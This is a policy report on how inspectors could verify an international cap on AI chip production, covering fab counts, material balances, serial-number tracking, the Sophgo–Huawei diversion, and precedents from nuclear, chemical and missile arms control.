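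The count of 13 logic sites is consistent with Scher and Thiergart's figure. Adding memory and packaging sites brings the total to 34, after removing five duplicates. Taiwan has 11 of them, China 9, South Korea 6 and the United States 5, with one each in Ireland, Japan and Malaysia. A few are still starting up or under construction, including Samsung's in Taylor and CXMT's in Shanghai.

Most AI chips come from far fewer places. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that only two or three plants ran TSMC's 5 nm process, which most AI chips then used. But TSMC's Tainan fab alone has at least eight sections, each as large as many whole fabs.

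Inspectors would need building plans from the companies, because press reports can differ even on how many buildings a site will have. On 12 July 2026, Taiwan's science minister announced more packaging plants for TSMC in Chiayi, where the first is already in mass production. AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026) reports two new plants, while Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reports three.

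The list of plants could grow to about 40 by the end of 2028, with Rapidus in Hokkaido, new Micron plants in Singapore and Taiwan, Amkor in Arizona and GlobalFoundries in New York. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to places likely to accept inspections later. Inspectors would also have to visit test houses and the contract manufacturers that assemble servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron as examples.

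### Following a chip through the plants

The checks would follow the order of production:

| Check | What inspectors would compare | How a firm might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declared capacity | The plant's list of machines with toolmakers' sales records | Hide a machine or a room |
| Wafers started | The fab's log with counters on its machines and purchases of blank wafers | Leave wafers out of the log |
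| Good dies out | Test results with the dies shipped and scrapped | Report good dies as scrap |
| HBM stacks received | The packaging plant's receipts with memory makers' shipments | Buy from an undeclared source |
| Packages finished | Good and failed packages with the parts used | Report good packages as failures |
| Serial numbers | The numbers on a sample of chips with a central register | Put one number on two chips |
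| Shipment | Chips leaving the plant with arrivals at a registered site | Divert chips on the way |

Much of this scheme comes from Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which adapts nuclear inspectors' methods to AI chips. To check a fab's capacity, Baker proposes that inspectors compare its layout with its declared design, which could reveal secret rooms, and search for undeclared machines.

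The number of EUV machines also limits how many wafers a fab can make. An EUV machine that exposes 230 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time can make about 1.4 million exposures a year. If each logic wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine can process about 70,000 wafers a year, and a fab with ten machines can't make more than about 700,000.

To count wafers, inspectors could install instruments on the machines or their power supplies, as Baker suggests, and monitor the fab's exits for undeclared shipments. They could also track the fab's purchases, since every finished wafer starts as a blank one that somebody sold. This method is more useful within one fab than across the industry, where Scher and Thiergart doubt that tracking raw materials would be worthwhile because many aren't specific to AI.

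The count of good dies is easier to falsify, because some dies on every wafer fail. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 large dies and 42 work. If the fab reported only 40, it would have two unrecorded dies from each wafer, or almost 5% of its output. Inspectors could prevent this by keeping rejected dies under seal and retesting a random sample before the fab destroyed them. If 1% of the rejects worked, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one working die. Honest fabs also reject a few good dies by mistake, so inspectors would look for an unusually high rate rather than a single case.

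Once each die has its own number, inspectors can count the dies exactly. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), suggest requiring a unique identifier on each AI-capable chip. Chipmakers commonly burn a number into a die when they first test it on the wafer. If the register started at that test rather than with the finished package, inspectors could trace a missing die to the plant that lost it.

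Shavit proposes a chain of custody for wafers, dies and finished chips in transit. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, a directory would link its number to that owner. Inspectors could later pick numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Baker adds that data centres might have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that an operator couldn't avoid showing a chip by claiming to have just shipped it.

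Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. They are judging the technology, and they assume strong political support. No international inspectorate appears to have tried this in a working fab.

### How one firm's false count shows up at another

A material balance checks that what entered a plant equals what left it plus stock and scrap. For each component at a packaging plant, the amount missing is:

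Missing = opening stock + received − used in packages − scrapped separately − closing stock

"Used in packages" includes parts in packages that failed. The result should be zero for both logic dies and HBM stacks. The "received" figure should come from the suppliers' records rather than the plant's own.

Nvidia's B300, for example, contains two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Suppose a packaging plant reports 100,000 good B300s and 3,000 failures in a month, with no change in stock. It should have received 206,000 dies and 824,000 stacks. If it secretly made another 1,000 chips, it would have needed 2,000 more dies and 8,000 more stacks. Its suppliers' records would show those parts, unless the suppliers were also lying:

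| Who reports falsely | Dies missing | HBM stacks missing |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant only | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Packaging plant and foundry | 0 | 8,000 |
| Packaging plant and memory maker | 2,000 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Inspectors could also estimate the size of the fraud from the number of missing dies or stacks, since 1,000 B300s would use 2,000 dies and 8,000 stacks. But the packaging plant could balance both counts by reporting 1,000 extra failures, so inspectors would have to see the failed packages as well as the good ones.

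Comparing figures across production stages works best when the firms are independent and based in different countries. TSMC both makes and packages the dies for most AI chips, so for those chips the memory makers provide the only outside count. If TSMC falsified its figures at both stages, memory shipments from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would still reveal the extra chips. For a chip that Samsung made entirely by itself, inspectors could compare Samsung's figures only with each other, so they would have to rely more on their own instruments and cameras.

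Chips without HBM also weaken the check. Some use LPDDR, an ordinary memory that makers sell to thousands of buyers, so a few missing shipments would be much harder to notice.

Unfinished chips also complicate the accounting. Epoch AI's estimates of 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026 and about eight weeks from packaging to shipment imply that around 900,000 packages would be in progress at any time. A 1% counting error would leave 9,000 chips unaccounted for. Inspectors could reduce this problem by counting stock at every plant on the same day. Chips missed by an honest mistake would turn up as finished goods in a later count, but diverted chips would not.

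### What a 0.1% error could hide

An extrapolation from analysts' estimates puts the world's 2026 output of AI chips at the equivalent of about 35 million H100s. If inspectors' count of that output were off by 0.1%, the equivalent of 35,000 H100s could be missing unnoticed. A country that knew the inspectors' margin of error could divert that many every year, though an error of that size wouldn't by itself mean that anyone had diverted chips.

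By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, satellites reliably find only sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, so a 0.1% error could conceal enough chips to fill three such sites:

| Counting error | Could be missing each year (H100-equivalents) | Number of 10,000-chip sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 350,000 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 35,000 | 3.5 |
| 0.03% | 10,500 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 3,500 | 0.35 |

Inspectors would have to count chips to within about 0.03%, or one chip in 3,300, to keep the number that go missing in a year below the smallest number that satellites can find.

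The satellite threshold is uncertain. It comes from a single open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed four between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a 10 MW site will provide more computing power as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents after two years.

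A country hiding 35,000 H100-equivalents could divide them among 35 buildings, with 1,000 in each. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site of that size typically uses air-cooled chillers of a kind also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Stopping the chips from leaving the factory would be much easier than finding them afterwards.

The missing 35,000 H100-equivalents a year would be about 15,200 B300s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. These would need about 30,400 logic dies, which would take roughly 725 wafers at 42 good dies per wafer. Fabs move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so these would fit in 29 boxes. But the chips would also need about 122,000 HBM stacks, and someone would have to remove both the wafers and the stacks without leaving a gap in any supplier's records.

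### How would inspectors recognise an AI die?

TSMC makes AI, phone and PC chips on the same lines, so to enforce a cap on AI wafers, inspectors would have to tell those wafers from the others. They could start with die size. Each of the B300's two logic dies covers around 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, while a phone processor covers about 100. A wafer therefore holds about 60 B300 dies or 600 phone processors, a difference inspectors could see at a glance.

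Die size can mislead inspectors, because designers can build an AI chip from several smaller dies. AMD builds its MI300 accelerators partly from computing dies of about 115 square millimetres, little bigger than a phone chip. Large dies are not always AI dies either, since some network switch chips are just as large.

A chip's circuits are a better guide to whether it is an AI chip. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips mainly by their large HBM capacity and by the units that multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI models. Phone chips also have matrix units, but these are much smaller, and the chips have no connections for HBM. Scher and colleagues warn that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside and that designs will change, and they leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

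Inspectors could check which chips a plant makes without examining every wafer. A foundry prints each design from its own set of photomasks, and the lithography machine records which mask it uses. The foundry could register every mask set as AI or non-AI, and inspectors could compare the register with the machines' records. To catch a false label, they could take a few wafers partway through production and look at the circuits under a microscope. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar sampling to check that chips contain required security features. Inspectors could also confirm that a fab makes only authorised designs, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes.

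Foundries already have much of the information inspectors would ask for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung can see much of their customers' designs. An independent laboratory could also estimate a finished chip's performance by taking it apart.

Some chips would remain hard to classify. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 card has a very large die and GDDR memory, and buyers use it for both graphics and AI. An agreement would have to say whether such chips count, perhaps by setting a limit on computing speed, since inspectors at a plant can check a chip against a published rule but can't tell how a customer will use it.

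### What would the fabs refuse to show?

A fab's most valuable secrets are its recipes, meaning the temperatures, gases, exposure doses and timings that make hundreds of steps work together. Foundries also guard their yields, because customers could use them to bargain over prices and rivals could use them to see how far behind they are. Customers' designs and order sizes are confidential too, and Nvidia, for example, wouldn't want AMD to know how many wafers it has booked.

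Inspectors' nationality would increase the risk of leaked trade secrets. A treaty led by the United States and China might send experts from both countries into the fabs of TSMC, which competes with Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Taiwan already treats such leaks as a matter of national security. In August 2025, its prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers over the theft of secrets about the company's 2 nm process.

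Baker acknowledges that inspecting chipmaking machines directly could disrupt production and raise more serious security concerns than inspecting finished chips. To count production, however, inspectors need only the number of wafers that passed through a machine, not the settings a competitor would want. A sealed counter could report only that number, and cameras could cover doors and loading bays instead of the equipment.

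The firm could also let inspectors detect changes to its production log without handing the log over. At the end of each day, it would give them a short code calculated from the full log. If anyone later altered an entry, the code would no longer match. Inspectors could choose a few entries at random and check them on site. Shavit suggests something similar for records of AI training. The method would not expose entries that were false from the start, so inspectors would still need the counters and the material balance.

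Yields are harder to keep secret, because anyone who knows how many wafers a plant started and how many good dies it produced can calculate them. The inspectorate could restrict these figures to a small team and publish only whether each firm stayed within its allowance. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country check chip designs under strict information security. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers would also help, since an employee can report a hidden production line without revealing how it works.

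New plants could make inspection easier. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors advise builders on how to design facilities that are easy to inspect. TSMC could design its next packaging plants in Chiayi this way, for example by sending every finished chip out through one monitored exit.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Even if inspectors counted every chip, they would not know who ends up with them. For example, 2.9 million TSMC dies reportedly reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied any business with Huawei. The dies were discovered in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found one inside.

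The dies were enough for over 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 30 times what a 0.1% counting error would hide in 2026. TSMC had strong reasons to obey the American rules, but it had apparently been deceived about its buyer. A factory inspection would have had the same weakness, because TSMC had made the wafers, recorded them and sold them to a listed customer, so its material balance would have been correct.

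Such a deception would not break a cap if the foundry had registered the dies as AI dies, because they would have counted towards its allowance even though the wrong company received them. But if the customer had passed them off as something else, the foundry would not have counted them. Inspectors should therefore check the design itself rather than accept the customer's description.

Inspectors could also check whether a customer could plausibly sell as many dies as it orders. Sophgo, for example, was a small company with no known AI product that sold in the millions. A customer that orders far too many deserves a visit, much as a bank investigates deposits that don't fit a client's income.

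TechInsights found the die only after TSMC had made most or all of the order. A chain of custody could have revealed the problem much sooner, because the dies would have had to arrive at a registered packaging plant, be paired with a matching supply of HBM and leave as numbered chips for a known data centre. TSMC could wait to release each batch until inspectors had confirmed where the previous one went. Chips take months to pass through packaging and assembly, so a dishonest customer might still divert several months' supply, but not 2.9 million dies.

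## How does the burden compare with nuclear and chemical arms control?

International inspectors already visit nuclear and chemical plants in most of the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, a system known as safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does a similar job at chemical plants. Both cover far more sites than the roughly 34 that a cap on AI chips would involve, but they inspect most of them for a few days a year at most. A chip cap would need inspectors to monitor each plant much more closely.

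### What the existing systems cover

The table also includes New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| System | Sites | Inspections a year | Inspectors | Yearly cost | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Over 1,400 (2025) | Nearly 3,000 (2025) | About 350 (press figure) | €171.4 million (2026 budget) | Amounts of uranium and plutonium |
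| Chemical Weapons Convention, industry | Roughly 5,000 | 210 (2026), 241 (2027) | No current figure | €33.2 million (2026 budget, including checks on weapons) | Declared chemicals and their uses |
| New START (expired February 2026) | 35 in Russia (2011) | Up to 18 by each side | Up to 10 per visit | No joint budget | Missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads |

The figure of 1,400 nuclear sites comes from the IAEA's annual statement, as summarised by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. The IAEA's figure for the year before was over 1,300. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals. It maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International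 reports, which is about 11 days per site. The number of inspectors is an unofficial count from heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) does not increase verification funding for inflation, even though the agency expects more work.

Checking the nuclear material a country has declared is easier than showing that it has no other. For 2025, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 countries, and for another 95 it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. Inspectors of chip plants would also find it harder to rule out hidden production than to check declared production, although a secret chip plant would be much harder to build than many secret nuclear facilities.

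Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, much of which is powder, liquid or gas that inspectors have to weigh and sample. Japan's Rokkasho plant, for example, should eventually separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that would be 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Each chip has a serial number, so inspectors can check whether a particular one is missing.

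The OPCW's inspections are much less frequent. At a rate of 210 inspections a year, the average chemical plant would wait about 24 years for one, though the OPCW goes more often to plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. According to India's statement on the *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), 241 inspections a year were normal before the pandemic. The OPCW (2025) approved a return to that number in 2027. Inspections can last up to four days at plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's second list, and one day at most other plants. Companies can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, and foundries would probably demand the same right.

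New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, which inspectors could check against a shared database. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and Russia never let them resume. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. As of November 2026, no successor appears to be in force.

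### Inspectors at the gates of missile plants

The best precedent for stationing inspectors at a factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep making a longer-range missile, the SS-25, at Votkinsk. But the SS-25's first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, which the same plant had assembled, so American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk to check what left the plant. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the banned Pershing II.

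Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years. The inspectors were not allowed to enter the factory buildings, but they could patrol the perimeter and check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. At Votkinsk, the Americans also X-rayed missile canisters and could have up to eight a year opened. They could tell the permitted missile from the banned one without learning how the plant made either.

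Resident inspectors could see a violation as it happened but could not stop it. In March 1990, during a dispute over the X-ray scanner, Soviet officials sent missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the American inspectors scan them. The inspectors reported this immediately, and the two governments later settled the dispute.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, US inspectors monitored the gates of a Russian missile plant at Votkinsk until 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile banned by the treaty, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Novator, a company in Yekaterinburg, reportedly developed the missile, so inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed it even if they had still been there. Inspectors at the gates of declared chip plants would also miss anything made at an undeclared one.

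Guarding the gates of a chip plant would be harder than guarding those of a missile plant, because chips are much smaller than missiles. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could ignore cars, which were too small to hold a missile. But a sealed box of 25 logic wafers fits in a car boot and holds enough good dies for about 525 of Nvidia's B300s. Guards would have to search bags and parcels as well as lorries, at sites where thousands of people work. They would also need the material balance, since it could reveal missing dies that searches failed to find.

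### A cap on the output of chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is closer to a supply cap, because it limited how much of a commercial product each country could make. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In the mid-1980s, roughly 20 companies made nearly all the CFCs produced outside the communist countries. Five were American, including DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply.

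The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol needed a common unit for different chemicals, as the designers of a chip cap would for different chips. They weighted each chemical by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A tonne of the solvent CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tonnes. AI chips could be weighted the same way, in H100-equivalents, though regulators would have to calculate a weight for every new chip.

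In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency gave the five CFC producers allowances based on their 1986 output and let them trade the allowances. Scarcity raised prices, so Congress taxed CFCs from 1990 to take back some of the producers' extra profit. A government could similarly tax the extra profit from a chip cap.

The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all CFC production in developed countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The phase-out happened largely without international inspectors. Governments reported their own figures, and members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol. A fund paid developing countries' costs, and in 1999 it promised China $150 million for closing its CFC plants.

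However, CFC producers could make money by selling substitutes, and a refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold. TSMC and the memory makers could sell more phone chips and ordinary memory under a cap, but neither would give AI companies the computing power they want. The firms and their customers would therefore have more reason to resist.

The protocol also had a serious breach after production officially ended. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, when they should have been falling. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions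 fell sharply by the end of that year.

This illegal production was only a few percent of what the world had made at its peak, and it delayed the ozone layer's recovery without reversing it. But it went on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. CFC-11 is simple to make from common industrial chemicals, so the number of legal producers was a poor measure of how many could cheat. Making AI chips requires a plant that costs billions, so this kind of cheating would be much harder. Hidden chips would be harder to detect, though, because scientists found the CFC-11 when it leaked into the air, and chips don't leave a trace like that.

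### Why so many countries built enrichment plants

Uranium enrichment is the most worrying precedent for anyone who expects chipmaking to stay concentrated. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need 3 to 5% and weapons usually need about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Four companies have nearly all the commercial capacity: Russia's Rosatom, China's CNNC, France's Orano, and the British, German and Dutch venture Urenco.

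Yet controls on the commercial suppliers did not stop the technology from spreading. Pakistan, India, Iran, Brazil and North Korea built plants with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its lighter and heavier forms. South Africa used a different method and made enough material for six bombs.

Pakistan built its plant partly with Urenco centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied while working for one of the company's Dutch subcontractors from 1972 to 1975. He also copied the names of companies that made the parts, then returned to Pakistan and ran its enrichment programme. European companies sold him many of the parts legally, because export controls covered complete centrifuges better than components. Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium within about ten years, and Khan's network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

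Having the designs did not guarantee success. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 but did not enrich uranium to reactor grade until 2006. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 without ever getting a plant working.

Countries also built enrichment plants for reasons other than making weapons. Until the 1970s, the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for Western reactors, and Urenco's founders wanted their own supply. In 1974, the United States stopped taking new orders because it had committed all its capacity. Foreign customers turned to Urenco and a French-led plant, and by the mid-1980s the United States had lost much of its export market. A chip cap would create a similar shortage, which would give buyers good reason to finance new suppliers.

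#### What would be harder to repeat with chips

The biggest difference is how large a new producer would have to be to undermine the controls. The world's enrichment plants can do about 60 million separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units, so a country could make a bomb a year with one 12,000th of the world's capacity. A chipmaker with that share of this year's AI chip output would make about 3,000 H100-equivalents, far too few to affect a cap on the world total.

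A centrifuge plant can also start small. Iran began with 164 machines and added thousands more over the following years. A fab, by contrast, needs its whole production line working before it can make a single good die, and then needs outside parts and service to keep running.

Finally, old centrifuge designs stay useful for longer than old chipmaking processes. In 2025, Iran was still running machines derived from a Dutch design of the early 1970s. If a chipmaker copied a process only ten years old, its AI chips would be far slower than today's. Chip controls would lose some of this advantage if the cap also slowed the development of new processes, because older plants would then fall behind less quickly.

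#### What would not

Employees can still carry secrets to a rival, as prosecutors say former TSMC and Samsung staff did, and middlemen can still hide the real buyer, as Sophgo reportedly did for Huawei. A government that wants its own supply can also ignore the market price, as Pakistan did, and keep funding production despite low yields and slow machines.

China already makes AI chips, so it would not have to start from nothing. Uranium enrichment is therefore little evidence of whether Brazil or Libya could build an AI chip industry, but it is a good reason to doubt that export controls alone would hold China back for decades.

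The difference in scale also disappears if an agreement limits training as well as production. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in about 39 days. Those chips are 0.003% of the world's output in 2026, which is less than the share of enrichment capacity needed for a bomb. A country might make them in a small plant, smuggle them in or take them from its existing stock.

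### How many inspectors would the chip plants need?

The number of inspectors would depend much more on how closely they watched each plant than on how many plants there were. The estimates below use a cost of about €490,000 per inspector, which is the IAEA's verification budget divided by its reported 350 inspectors. This figure includes laboratories, cameras, satellite images and office staff.

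| Level of inspection at 34 sites | Inspectors | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA's average of 11 days per site | 9–10 | €5 million |
| 10 resident inspectors per site | 340 | €170 million |
| 30 resident inspectors per site, as at Votkinsk | 1,020 | €500 million |

Watching one exit around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them. Ten residents could therefore staff two posts, and thirty could staff six. A very large site, such as TSMC's in Tainan, could need more.

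A chip cap with 30 inspectors at every site would employ nearly three times as many inspectors as the IAEA, but at one-fortieth as many sites. The industry could easily afford the inspections, since a cost of €500 million would be about 1% of the value of this year's high-bandwidth memory (roughly $60 billion), or about €14 for each H100-equivalent produced.

Governments might pay less reliably. When the OPCW approved its latest budget, 32 of its members were behind on their contributions. A levy on each chip would give the inspectorate a steadier income, but governments should still provide some of its money so that it doesn't depend on high chip output to pay its staff.

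### Would fewer sites make enforcement easier?

Fewer sites would probably make a cap on production alone easier to enforce. Arms control negotiators have used this argument before. The original START treaty of 1991 allowed 28 inspections a year, when the Soviet Union had about 70 relevant sites. New START allowed only 18, which American officials defended partly by noting that Russia had 35 sites. Inspectors could still visit about half of the Russian sites in a year, compared with 40% of the Soviet sites under the earlier treaty.

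With few plants, inspectors could also live at each one and learn its normal routine. If one of 34 chip plants failed to report its wafer count on time, inspectors would know the same day and could check with the plant's suppliers, whereas the OPCW might take a long time to discover that one small chemical plant among thousands had failed to declare itself.

But losing access to even a few plants can ruin such a system. Iran has only four declared enrichment plants, according to JNS's *IAEA unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after war*. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged ones. War stopped all IAEA field inspections in the country in February 2026. In March, the IAEA (2026) said it had not had access to Iran's declared enriched uranium for more than eight months and could not give assurances that none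 had been diverted. By early June, it had managed one more field inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

Taiwan has 11 of the 34 chip sites, including the plants that make most of the world's AI chips. If its packaging plants handled 80% of world output and a crisis kept inspectors out for three months while production continued, the inspectors would be unable to verify about 7 million H100-equivalents. That is 200 times the number that could go undetected in a year because of a 0.1% counting error. A war would probably also halt much of the production, but a political dispute might not.

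Inspectors would also find it harder to stop shipments from a chip plant than from a missile plant. If a dispute held up an SS-25 missile at Votkinsk, only the Soviet military had to wait. Closing the exits of a TSMC packaging plant for a week would delay orders for customers around the world, and their governments would press the inspectors to let shipments resume. An agreement could reduce that pressure by letting inspectors hold only the disputed batch and let the rest ship.

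The advantage of having few sites largely disappears if governments also want to control how chips are used. If the roughly 20 million existing frontier AI chips were in data centres of 10,000 each, inspectors would have to cover about 2,000 sites, more than the IAEA does now. Very large data centres would reduce that number, but small ones could matter too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers could combine several groups of about 5,000 chips each for one large training run.

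In that report, Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to keep track of chips after they leave the factory. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Or each chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. This would avoid many inspections, but the chip has to sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could leave another device at the declared site to answer in the chip's place.

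Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is being used for, so Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast links internally but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model across several groups. Inspectors would still have to visit the data centres to install and check these limits.
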